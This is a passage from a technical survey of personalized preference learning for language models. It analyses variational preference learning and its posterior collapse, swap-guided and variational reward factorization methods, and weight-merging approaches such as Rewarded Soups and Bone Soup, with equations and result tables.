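The effect of the KL term depends on how many comparisons it is weighed against. A full bound adds up the fit over all of a user's comparisons and subtracts the KL term once. Poddar and colleagues write the objective with one comparison for each KL term. If two equally common types of user always disagree about a pair, knowing the type reduces the loss on that comparison by at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$. But a latent variable that distinguishes the types adds at least 0.69 to the KL term on average, so encoding the type can never produce a net gain.

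In practice, developers multiply the KL term by a small weight. Poddar and colleagues used 0.0001 for Pets and 0 for UltraFeedback-P. With a weight of 0, nothing stops the encoder from shrinking $s_u$ toward 0. The standard deviations in those experiments therefore aren't a reliable measure of uncertainty about the user, even though providing one is part of the method's appeal.

### Rewards on different scales

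VPL's rewards are meant to train one policy for all users, which is harder if some users' rewards are much larger than others'. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of $z$ produced rewards on vastly different scales. They illustrate the problem with two states, A and B, where rewards of 100 and 50 explain a preference for A exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. The gap is 50 in both cases, so this example shows that the offset is arbitrary but doesn't explain the differences in scale. Those arise because, if a simulated user never makes a mistake, a larger gap always fits the choices slightly better, so the size of the rewards depends on when training stops.

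Their solution replaces each reward with the average chance that the user would prefer this state to others from the data:

$$\tilde r(s,z)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\sigma\big(r(s,z)-r(s',z)\big)\Big].$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1. In the example below, two users rank three states in the same order, but one user's rewards are ten times as large as the other's. Each state is compared with all three states, including itself, and the comparison with itself counts as a tie.

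| State | Reward, user 1 | Reward, user 2 | Win probability, user 1 | Win probability, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best | 2 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The ratio of the second user's range to the first user's has fallen from 10 to 1.6. But the win probability is a Borda count over one person's preferences, so once a state beats nearly all the others, making it much better hardly raises its score.

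Poddar and colleagues call this version VPL-SPO because it resembles an earlier method, self-play preference optimization. They also tried dividing each user's rewards by that user's average reward, which gave very poor results in their maze task. Since the offset is arbitrary, the average can be close to zero or negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the ranking. Dividing by the largest reward worked better.

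The same problem would arise with a language model. Under the KL-regularized objective, multiplying a user's rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty $\beta$ by ten, so that user would get a far more extreme policy for no good reason.

### One policy for many users

The policy $\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)$ takes $z$ as an input. During training, the developer repeatedly samples a $z$ from the prior and trains the policy to maximize the reward for that $z$. At deployment, the encoder infers $z$ from a new user's answers, and the policy acts on it without further training.

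This only works if the encoder places real users where the prior puts its samples. The KL term keeps the two distributions close. With a KL weight of 0, as in the UltraFeedback-P experiments, the encoder could place users in regions the policy was never trained on. Poddar and colleagues didn't face this problem because they trained policies only in simulated control tasks and tested only the reward model on language.

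The control tasks all leave the user's goal unstated. In a maze, users want the robot to go to one of two places. On a tabletop, a robot arm puts a box in one of two preferred positions. In a simulated home, a robot puts a bowl in one of five places or sorts kitchen objects by either use or material. Policies trained on pooled rewards, or on the score distributions of distributional preference learning, settled on one goal or chose between them at random. VPL's policies mostly reached the goal the user wanted, and in the maze they did about as well as a policy given the true goals. VPL also beat the alternatives when the maze had ten possible goals and when 100 users ranked the five places for the bowl.

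These tasks have a small set of possible tastes, each of which is a clear goal. The results show that the full process, from comparisons to behaviour, can work, but they provide little evidence about whether an encoder can infer a person's tastes from pairs of long texts.

### Results on language

The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 are the versions of UltraFeedback-P with two and four types of user.

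| Model | Pets, dog–cat pairs | Pets, all pairs | UF-P-2, GPT-2 | UF-P-4, GPT-2 | UF-P-2, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 63.3 | 94.9 | 49.8 | 53.5 | 47.2 |
| Distributional preference learning | 70.6 | 95.0 | 49.6 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| VPL | 100 | 100 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 76.4 |

The gain on UF-P-2 is about 25 to 29 points. The pooled model is at chance because Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two user types disagree. This also means that one answer is in principle enough to identify a user's type, though the encoder receives eight.

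VPL's remaining errors probably don't come from misjudging the user's type. When Poddar and colleagues trained on honesty users alone, so that there was only one type, the pooled model scored 77.0% and VPL 77.2%. VPL's 75–76% on UF-P-2 is thus close to what it would score if it knew each user's type. The single-type test also shows that VPL's added components don't reduce accuracy when there is nothing to personalize.

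They also reversed some of the answers that the encoder receives at test time. VPL still outperformed the pooled model with 25% of the answers reversed. With 50% reversed it did no better, as expected, because the answers then contain no information. The 25% test is less demanding than it sounds, because if every question separates two types of user, a majority vote over eight such answers still identifies the right type 93% of the time.

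Inference is also easier because the encoder's comparisons came from a fixed pool of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. The same questions recur throughout training, so the encoder can memorize which answer goes with which type of user without learning anything general about honesty or helpfulness. Poddar and colleagues compare the pool to a set of survey questions and list it as a limitation, since people in ordinary conversations don't answer the same 16 questions.

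### Posterior collapse

VPL can fail through posterior collapse, a common problem in the variational autoencoders from which it derives. The reward model doesn't use the latent variable, and the encoder returns the prior for every user, with means near 0 and standard deviations near 1, so the KL term falls to zero. All users then get the same rewards, and VPL becomes a pooled model that takes more compute than an ordinary one.

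Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that VPL collapses on UltraFeedback-P. During VPL's training, the reward model made nearly the same predictions with the inferred $z$ as with random noise from the prior.

They suggest two reasons why the reward model ignores $z$. First, people's feedback is noisy and hard to compress into a single vector, so $z$ is an unreliable signal early in training and the model learns to disregard it. Second, the model already sees the full prompt and both responses, and can predict many choices without $z$. How well the second reason holds depends on how much users agree. The text is enough if everyone prefers the better-written answer, but if two types of user always make opposite choices, the text can't show which type is choosing, and a model that ignores $z$ stays at 50%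 accuracy.

Researchers don't always use "posterior collapse" in this sense. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) applies the term to what happened in two robot-control environments, where VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers instead of means. This numerical failure also prevents personalization, but it needs a different remedy from a reward model that has learned to ignore a valid $z$.

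### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim began with an experiment on Pets. For each user, they created a second user with the same pairs but every choice reversed, and ran both through VPL's encoder. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the encoder gave both users the same mean and standard deviation. Training succeeded with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, and the reversed user's mean was roughly the negative of the original user's, $m_{\text{swap}}\approx-m$, while the variance stayed the same.

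Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains the encoder to produce this pattern. If $\ell$ is the vector of log-variances, SPL adds the following loss:

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(m,m_{\text{swap}})\big)+\eta\,\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so the first term is 0 when the two means are opposite and 1 when they coincide. The second term is 0 when the log-variances point the same way, and Kim and Kim give it a small weight, $\eta=0.1$. For an encoder that ignores the labels, the first term would be at its maximum of 1. But the cosine depends only on direction, so two tiny opposite means satisfy the loss almost as well as two large ones, and the loss alone doesn't make the encoder's signal strong.

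The second change lets the posterior take shapes other than a Gaussian. SPL passes the sample $z_0$ through two steps of an inverse autoregressive flow, a sequence of reversible transformations. Each step stretches and shifts the vector:

$$z_k=\text{shift}_k(z_{k-1},c_d)+\text{scale}_k(z_{k-1},c_s)\odot z_{k-1},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Within a step, the shift and scale of each coordinate depend only on the coordinates before it, which makes the probability density of the result easy to compute.

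An ordinary flow would feed both functions the same extra output $c$ from the encoder. SPL also computes $c_{\text{swap}}$ for the reversed user and splits the information in two:

$$c_d=\tfrac12(c-c_{\text{swap}}),\qquad c_s=\tfrac12(c+c_{\text{swap}}).$$

Reversing the choices flips the sign of $c_d$ and leaves $c_s$ unchanged. A mirrored user should have a mirrored $z$, which requires the opposite shift and the same scale, so SPL uses $c_d$ for the shift and $c_s$ for the scale. Kim and Kim prove that this split lowers an upper bound on the violation of the mirror pattern, but this doesn't guarantee a smaller violation in any particular model.

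Finally, SPL uses $z$ to rescale and shift the embedding of each response, whereas VPL appends $z$ to the embedding. This is meant to give $z$ more influence when the evidence is stronger.

Kim and Kim detect collapse by measuring the percentage of active units, which are the coordinates of $z$ whose mean varies noticeably across test samples. The table gives these percentages for a KL weight of $3\times10^{-6}$.

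| Dataset | Base model | Pooled accuracy | VPL accuracy | SPL accuracy | VPL active units | SPL active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 | 88 | 93 |
| UF-P-2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 91 | 97 |
| UF-P-4 | Llama 3.2 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 | 0 | 82 |
| UF-P-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 | 0 | 96 |

On UF-P-4, VPL collapsed at every KL weight tested, and SPL beat the pooled model by 4.5 to 4.8 points. On UF-P-2, SPL gained only about one point and VPL gained nothing, although around 90% of VPL's units were active. So active units don't show that $z$ is useful. The encoder's output can vary with the particular questions in the sample without containing anything that helps the reward model.

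The ablations on UF-P-4 show that the modified flow is essential. With the 8B model, the mirrored loss alone left accuracy at 57.2% with no active units, and the flow alone reached 59.1%. Adding either the mirrored loss or the new conditioning to the flow gave 62.1%. The smaller model depended more on the mirrored loss, without which its accuracy fell from 61.6% to 58.5%. Replacing the modified flow with an ordinary one lowered accuracy by about two points on both models. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the smaller model's accuracy hardly changed, at 61.4%, but it dropped to 58.1% without the new conditioning.

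SPL helps most on UF-P-4, which is a little surprising. If there are two user types that disagree on every pair, reversing a helpfulness user's choices produces exactly an honesty user. With four types, reversing an honesty user's choices produces a user who always prefers the less honest answer, and the dataset contains no such user. The reversed users probably help because they make the encoder's output depend on which answers each user chose, not because they resemble real people.

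Two later projects build on this work. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts VPL to training in which each client's comparisons stay on its own device. To counter collapse in this setting, it replaces the standard prior with a learned mixture of other clients' posteriors. *VISTA* (2026) infers people's values from a few survey answers and reuses the mirrored loss. It then refines each person's mean with 100 optimization steps, since a shared encoder may fit some people poorly. It selects models by the difference between steered and shuffled results on validation data. This is a better check for collapse than active units because it measures whether information about the individual improves the predictions.

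### Why the two studies disagree about VPL

Poddar and colleagues found that VPL gained 25 points or more on UF-P-2, while Kim and Kim found a gain of 0.1. The dataset has the same name in both papers, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Poddar and colleagues | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | GPT-2, Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Data | About 4,000 pairs per type | 55,636 training samples, 6,042 test samples |
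| Comparisons given to the encoder | 8, from a pool of 100 or 16 | Up to 8, from a pool of 16 |
| KL weight | 0 | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Pooled accuracy | 49.8%, 47.2% | 62.3%, 62.6% |
| VPL accuracy | 74.8%, 76.4% | 62.4%, 62.7% |

Kim and Kim's data can't be the same as the original data, given the pooled model's accuracy. A pooled model can reach 62% only if at least a quarter of the test comparisons come from pairs on which the types don't oppose each other, and the original data contained no such pairs. The sample counts also differ. Kim and Kim have exactly twice as many samples for four types as for two, so the number per type is constant. In the original data, it rose from about 4,000 with two types to 7,500 with four, because the two-type version had a stricter filter. Kim and Kim may have applied the milder filter to both.

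Filtering explains why their pooled model is better, but not why VPL fails to improve on it. As a rough estimate, suppose their reward model judges 75% of pairs correctly when the user's preferences are known, as VPL did in the original experiments. A pooled accuracy of 62% then implies that the types disagree on about half of the comparisons, and that knowing the type would raise accuracy to 75%. VPL got almost none of that improvement, and SPL got about one point.

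The Llama 3 models are newer and stronger than GPT-2, so a lack of ability in the base models is an unlikely cause, but they may still make the encoder harder to train. Even on Pets, where one dog–cat choice reveals the user's type, VPL scored 99.7% with the 3B model and only 75.3% with the 8B model. SPL scored 100% with both, so the data contained the necessary information and VPL's training failed to use it.

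The difference in KL weight could matter more than its size suggests. The collapse may happen because the reward model doesn't learn to use $z$ early in training, which leaves the KL term as the only thing acting on the encoder. The Adam optimizer rescales its steps, so even a tiny penalty can then pull the encoder all the way to the prior. A weight of exactly 0, which Kim and Kim didn't test, removes that pull. This explanation is more plausible than the KL penalty outweighing the benefit of an informative $z$, because a weight of $3\times10^{-6}$ is far too small for that. If the size of the penalty were the cause, collapse should also have been least likely at the lowest weight. But on UF-P-2, VPL had no active units at the lowest weight, $3\times10^{-7}$, and about 90% at a weight ten times as large.

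My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it blamed one factor, because no experiment changes them one at a time.

 

Poddar, Wan and colleagues published the code and data for their language experiments in *vpl_llm*, so another group could run VPL on both versions of the dataset with a KL weight of 0 and with a small positive weight. Until then, the 25-point gain is best read as a result about pairs chosen for disagreement, under training settings that other researchers haven't reproduced.

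### Variational reward factorization

Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorization (VRF) combines the variational approach with a reward basis. It keeps LoRe's formula and its constraint on the user weights, but infers the weights from a distribution over users instead of fitting them directly.

The encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a Gaussian with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. VRF multiplies these Gaussians together, which gives more influence to the comparisons with less uncertainty:

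$$m_u=\frac{\sum_i m_i/s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2},\qquad s_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}.$$

For example, if one comparison has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, they combine into a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.45.

Each base function $R_k$ also has a Gaussian in the same space, with a learned mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\tau_k$. The user's weight on a function depends on how close the two Gaussians are, as measured by the squared Wasserstein distance:

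$$d_k=\frac1D\Big(\lVert m_u-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert s_u-\tau_k\rVert^2\Big),\qquad w_{u,k}=\frac{e^{-d_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}.$$

$D$ is the number of dimensions and $T$ is a temperature. With two functions at distances of 0.5 and 1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38 for $T=1$, and 0.99 and 0.01 for $T=0.1$.

VRF also makes its predictions more cautious when the base functions disagree. If $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the two responses on function $k$, it computes the weighted mean $\bar\Delta$ and the weighted variance $v$ of these differences, and predicts

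$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

In the earlier example, with differences of 0.8 and −0.6 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the adjustment lowers the probability only from 59.4% to 58.7%. If the differences are ten times as large, the probability falls from 98% to 71%. The adjustment doesn't change which response ranks higher, so it can improve ranking accuracy only by changing what the model learns in training.

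Two further terms shape the space. The first penalizes base functions whose Gaussians lie too close together. The second is a KL term like VPL's, but its prior is an equal mixture of the base functions' Gaussians, which draws users towards tastes found in the population. Replacing this prior with a standard Gaussian lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM and by 1.6 points on PRISM.

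### How VRF compares with the other methods

Lee and colleagues trained every method on the same small language model, Qwen3 0.6B. The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent on PersonalLLM, where each unseen user supplies nine comparisons.

| Method | Most diverse users, seen | Most diverse users, unseen | Most similar users, seen | Most similar users, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 90.3 | 90.5 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
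| VPL | 86.4 | 86.9 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| PAL | 88.8 | 89.3 | 93.0 | 92.8 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 | 92.7 | 92.5 |
| PReF | 94.4 | 81.1 | 94.3 | 90.4 |
| VRF | 95.6 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 96.4 |

VRF performs best throughout and is the only personalized method that beats the pooled model for unseen users. PReF does nearly as well for seen users but loses 13 points on the most diverse unseen ones, which suggests that it overfits their nine comparisons.

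These results conflict with LoRe's original tests, which used the same kind of users but a frozen embedding. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the whole language model, and the pooled model improved from 86% to 90% while LoRe dropped from 93% to 89%. These users fit LoRe's assumption by construction, so its poor result is better evidence about the training than about the reward basis. Lee and colleagues say they tuned the other methods according to each method's original protocol, but those protocols were designed for different base models, so VRF's lead may be partly due to tuning.

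The differences are smaller with real choices. On TL;DR, with 150 comparisons per seen user, VRF was 62.4% accurate for unseen users, compared with 61.0% for LoRe, 60.6% for PAL, 60.4% for the pooled model and 56.7% for VPL. On PRISM, VRF scored 61.6%, PAL 60.8%, the pooled model 60.2%, LoRe 59.7% and VPL 58.8%. VRF beat the pooled model by 2 points on TL;DR and 1.4 points on PRISM, with standard deviations of about half a point to one point across five runs.

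Some of that advantage may come from better shared training. On PRISM, VRF's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when each user supplied one comparison. One noisy choice reveals very little about a person, so VRF's lead there probably comes from better base functions or default weights. Lee and colleagues attribute the lead to patterns shared across users, which is consistent with this. Testing VRF with another user's comparisons would show how much of the gain comes from personalization.

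VRF computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that fit weights by gradient descent. All of these methods also need the language model to process the user's comparisons first.

The method's treatment of uncertainty is less convincing than its accuracy. Lee and colleagues want $s_u$ to be larger for users whose choices conflict. But the formula for $s_u$ contains only the individual standard deviations, and the encoder computes each one from a single comparison. For given standard deviations, two comparisons with means of −3 and 3 give the same $s_u$ as two with equal means, and every extra comparison lowers it. If all the base functions have the same standard deviations, $s_u$ also cancels out of the weights and has no effect on the reward.

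The variance $v$ has a different problem, which is that it doesn't distinguish between a user who values two things and uncertainty about which one the user values. A user who reliably weights brevity at 70% and warmth at 30% would get cautious predictions whenever the two conflict, no matter how many comparisons they had supplied.

The cautious predictions tend to be better calibrated than the pooled model's, so those made with 70% confidence are right closer to 70% of the time. On PRISM, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On TL;DR, it fell from 13.5 to 7.6 with 100 comparisons per seen user but rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2, with 150. Lee and colleagues compared calibration only against the pooled model, so we can't tell whether the improvement comes from modelling uncertainty about users or would appear in any personalized model with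 less extreme predictions.

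## Weight merging: a user as a mixture of fine-tuned models

The reward models described so far score text for each user but don't write any. Weight merging produces a language model for each user without a separate training run. A developer fine-tunes several copies of one model, each on a different reward, and then averages their parameters in proportions that suit the user. If copy $i$ has parameters $\theta_i$, the user's model is

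$$\theta_u=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_{u,i}\,\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_{u,i}\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_{u,i}=1.$$

Suppose one parameter equals 0.20 in a copy trained for brevity and 0.40 in a copy trained for warmth. For a user with merging coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25, the merged parameter is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.25. The merged model is the same size as each copy and takes the same amount of compute to run.

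### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. For example, a network with two hidden units, $f(x)=v_1\max(0,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,w_2x)$, computes $f(x)=x$ when $w=(1,-1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$. Swapping the two units gives $w=(-1,1)$ and $v=(-1,1)$, which computes the same function. But the average of the two networks has all parameters equal to zero, so it outputs 0 for every input. Networks trained separately from random starting points can easily differ in the order of their hidden units.

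Copies of one pretrained model begin with every unit in the same role, and fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, rely on this to merge models trained on different rewards. Their method needs a property called linear mode connectivity, which they define for several rewards as

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)\qquad\text{for every reward }k\text{ and all coefficients }\lambda.$$

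If the brevity copy scores 2 for warmth and the warmth copy scores 6, an equal merge must score at least 4 to satisfy the property. This is a modest requirement, because a developer could average 4 by tossing a coin to decide which copy answers each request. The property guarantees that merging is no worse than the coin toss, but it doesn't guarantee a good compromise.

Rame and colleagues treat the property as a working hypothesis because nobody has a full theoretical explanation of it. It fails for networks trained from scratch. It still held when they doubled the length of fine-tuning on two tasks, which could have moved the copies too far apart.

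When fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, a network's output is roughly linear in them, which partly explains why merging works. The merged model's output is close to the weighted average of the fine-tuned copies' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the copies. Merging therefore approximates a decoding-time method that runs all the copies and combines their outputs. On image captioning, combining the outputs of two models worked better than merging them, but it doubled the compute needed for generation.

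### The first experiments with rewards

For text, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B with LoRA adapters and reinforcement learning on five tasks, including summarizing news and answering technical questions. Each task had two publicly available reward models, though one test with an assistant used four. For summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other faithfulness to the article.

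They compared the merged models with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a new model for each weighting of the rewards. To summarize each method's trade-offs in one number, they measured the area between its scores and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, multi-objective training did better, with 0.340 against 0.367 for merging. On Reddit posts, merging did better, with 1.176 against 1.186. Merging needed only two training runs to cover the range of trade-offs.

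The text experiments were fairly easy, though. The models generated only 16 to 32 tokens at a time, and the experiments used the same reward models for training and evaluation. On three of the five tasks, all the reward models scored whether a response was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training, so their scores were unlikely to conflict much. Rame and colleagues found that merging compared best with multi-objective training when the rewards were similar. It did worse when one of the rewards was METEOR, a captioning metric that conflicted with the others, and they expect less favourable results for fully opposed rewards.

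### Merging for stated preferences

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, chose preferences that do conflict. They defined three dimensions, each with two opposite options: a response can be suitable for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. A simulated user picks one option from each dimension, which gives eight types of user.

The method has four steps.

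1. A 30-billion-parameter language model, Tulu, writes pairs of responses to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4 picks the one that better fits a given preference.
2. A reward model learns from these choices. It also sees neutral responses and responses written for the opposite preference, because training only on pairs of suitable responses made the later reinforcement learning less robust.
3. Reinforcement learning produces a separate adapter of the 7-billion-parameter Tulu for each of the six preferences.
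4. For a given user, the system merges the three policies that match the user's choices.

The strongest competitor, prompted multi-objective training, trains a single policy on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written in the prompt. Another baseline, multitask training, trains one model to imitate the responses that GPT-4 picked. The evaluation used 50 prompts, with GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers as judges. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

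| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Multitask training | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted multi-objective training | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Unmodified Tulu | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |

GPT-4 ranked merging first, while the human judges ranked prompted multi-objective training first. In direct comparisons of the two, GPT-4 favoured merging by 174 to 154, with 72 ties, and people favoured the prompted model by 86 to 67, with 87 ties. If the methods were equally good and every judgment were independent, gaps at least this large would occur about 29% of the time for GPT-4 and 15% for the human judges. GPT-4 and people may disagree, but these results don't establish which method is better.

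For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the human win rates in the paper's main table also don't match the counts of wins and losses in its appendix. Average win rates computed from the counts are 57.5% for multitask training, 57.2% for prompted multi-objective training and 54.2% for Personalized Soups. This puts merging third, behind multitask training, a simple imitation method. Jang and colleagues present their results as a case where merging outperforms multitask training, but GPT-4's judgments support that claim better than the human judgments do.

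Some published samples from the merged models also contain nonsense. One response to a question about bananas includes the advice not to be a "herhang goiter". Without samples from the separate policies, it is hard to know whether merging or reinforcement learning caused this.

### Training and storage

Merging has a clearer advantage in how much training it requires. With ten dimensions and two options for each, 20 policies would be enough to serve all 1,024 combinations. Prompted multi-objective training doesn't need a separate policy for each combination either, but the version that Jang and colleagues tested has to be trained on all of them.

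They tested this by adding two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which brought the number of combinations to 16. Merging required training only two new policies, while the prompted model had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. The experiment had no human evaluation.

Weight merging also requires little storage. If each adapter takes 35 megabytes, the size Hu and colleagues reported for GPT-3, six policies take up 210 megabytes beyond the shared model. Storing six coefficients for each of a million users adds about 24 megabytes, whereas a million separate adapters would need 35 terabytes. However, a server must build each user's merged adapter when a request arrives or keep a copy ready.

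### Which coefficients are best

It seems natural to merge in the same proportions as the user's preferences, so that someone who values brevity and warmth equally gets an equal mixture. This is not always right. Suppose each reward falls off quadratically around the parameters that maximize it:

$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\eta_i\lVert\theta-\theta_i\rVert^2.$$

The curvature $\eta_i$ measures how quickly the reward drops as the model moves away from its optimum. A user with preference weights $\mu_i$ wants the model that maximizes $\sum_i\mu_iR_i(\theta)$. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so

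$$\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i(\theta-\theta_i)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta^*=\frac{\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i}.$$

The best model is therefore a merge of the separately trained ones, but its coefficients are proportional to $\mu_i\eta_i$. With equal preference weights and curvatures of 1 and 4, the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. The following table places the two optima at 0 and 1 on a line and shows how much reward each merge loses.

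| Coefficient of model 2 | Loss on reward 1 | Loss on reward 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The equal merge is worse for this user than model 2 alone. Moving the merge away from model 1 loses the user little, because model 1's reward falls slowly with distance.

Rame and colleagues prove the result for quadratic rewards that each have the same curvature in every direction, assuming that each training run reaches the optimum of its reward. They argue that the quadratic form is realistic while the parameters stay close together.

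The result also shows why the scale of each reward matters. Multiplying a reward by four quadruples its curvature but does not move its optimum. Merging by preference weights does not account for the change in curvature, so a developer who merges this way has to put the rewards on comparable scales first.

Using the preference weights as merging weights ($\lambda=\mu$) gives the best model when, near the reference model, each reward is roughly linear in the parameters, the KL penalty supplies all the curvature, and every training run uses the same penalty. All the objectives then have the same curvature. A strong penalty and short training bring merging closer to this case.

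### Competing rewards

A reward usually has different curvatures in different directions, and each direction may then call for its own coefficient. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate the problem with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The two rewards have equal curvature for $x$, but their curvatures for $y$ are 1 and 4. A user who weights the rewards equally therefore needs merge coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 for $x$ but 0.2 and 0.8 for $y$, so no single pair works for both.

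Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction, and suppose that each reward falls by $D$ when the model trained on it is replaced by the other. For equal preference weights, the best merge can fall short of the true optimum by up to $0.03D$ when $M=2$ and $0.17D$ when $M=10$. The proof assumes that the two rewards curve along the same axes.

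The solution of Xie and colleagues, called Bone Soup, is to train each model on a mixture of the rewards. In their example, one model trains on $0.6r_1+0.4r_2$ and the other on $0.4r_1+0.6r_2$. These models lie closer to the compromises that users with mixed preferences want. If the columns of a matrix $B$ hold the mixtures used in training, the merging coefficients for preference weights $\mu$ are

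$$\lambda=B^{-1}\mu.$$

The table compares the methods for the user with equal preferences.

| Model | $(x,y)$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True optimum | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |
| Separate rewards, equal merge | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Separate rewards, best coefficients | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Bone Soup | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |

Bone Soup is nearly perfect here, but it does worse for a user who cares only about $r_1$. For that user, the formula gives coefficients of 3 and −2, which extrapolate beyond the trained models to the point (1, 0.06), and the user loses 0.87 of reward. Training on separate rewards would have produced this user's ideal model directly. The choice of training mixtures therefore affects whether moderate or extreme users get better models.

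In experiments with Llama 2 7B, Xie and colleagues measured the area covered by each method's trade-offs, where higher is better. Bone Soup scored 1.24 and Rewarded Soups 1.06 for helpfulness against harmlessness, 1.24 and 1.12 for helpfulness against humour, and 1.12 and 0.61 for two rewards on Reddit summaries. A prompt-based method scored higher on the summaries, at 1.23, but followed the requested preferences less reliably.

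Bone Soup also includes a step that moves the merged model further from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This step could help ordinary merging too, so some of Bone Soup's advantage may come from it rather than from the mixed rewards. The evaluation relied entirely on reward models and GPT-4.

### From a user's choices to coefficients

Both original methods require information about what the user wants. Jang and colleagues have users declare their preferences. Rame and colleagues either use known preference weights or try different merges and keep the one that scores best on the user's reward. A record of which responses a user chose must be converted into coefficients before either method can use it.

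The user weights from a low-rank reward model could serve as merging coefficients. With LoRe, a developer would train one policy for each function in the reward basis, then merge the policies using a new user's weights. LoRe's weights can be used as they are, but PReF's can be negative, which would take the merge outside the range of the trained models.

This would work only if the weights that predict a user's choices are also the best merging coefficients, and the quadratic example shows that they can differ. The basis also matters, because policies trained on two different sets of base functions could merge into different models even if both sets predict the same choices equally well.

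Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, tested this step with reward functions chosen in advance. Their method, Bayesian pairwise merging, infers a user's weights $w$ over $L$ rewards. For each comparison, it divides the differences in reward by the largest of them, which gives a vector $d$ with entries between −1 and 1. The chance that the user prefers response A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{w\cdot d}{\tau}\right),$$

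where a small temperature $\tau$ means that the user chooses consistently. The method starts from a prior centred on equal weights, updates it with the user's choices, and uses the posterior mean of $w$ as the merging coefficients. With no comparisons, it returns an equal merge of all the models.

Shen and colleagues state two assumptions behind the claim that this merge is the best available. The user's choices must follow the formula above, and the merge with coefficients $w$ must maximize the user's reward among all possible merges. They call the second assumption preference–merge correspondence, and it can fail when curvature is unequal.

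They trained 29 adapters for summarizing radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for short stories. Language models playing six or seven personas per task supplied the comparisons and later judged the results. The table shows how often the personas preferred the outputs of Bayesian pairwise merging to a competitor's, leaving out ties and judgments that changed with the order of the responses.

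| Competitor | Radiology, 100 comparisons | Radiology, 500 | Captions, 100 | Captions, 500 | Stories, 100 | Stories, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 91.7% | 88.4% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 64.3% | 76.1% |
| Base model, no adapters | 76.8% | 76.7% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 81.4% |
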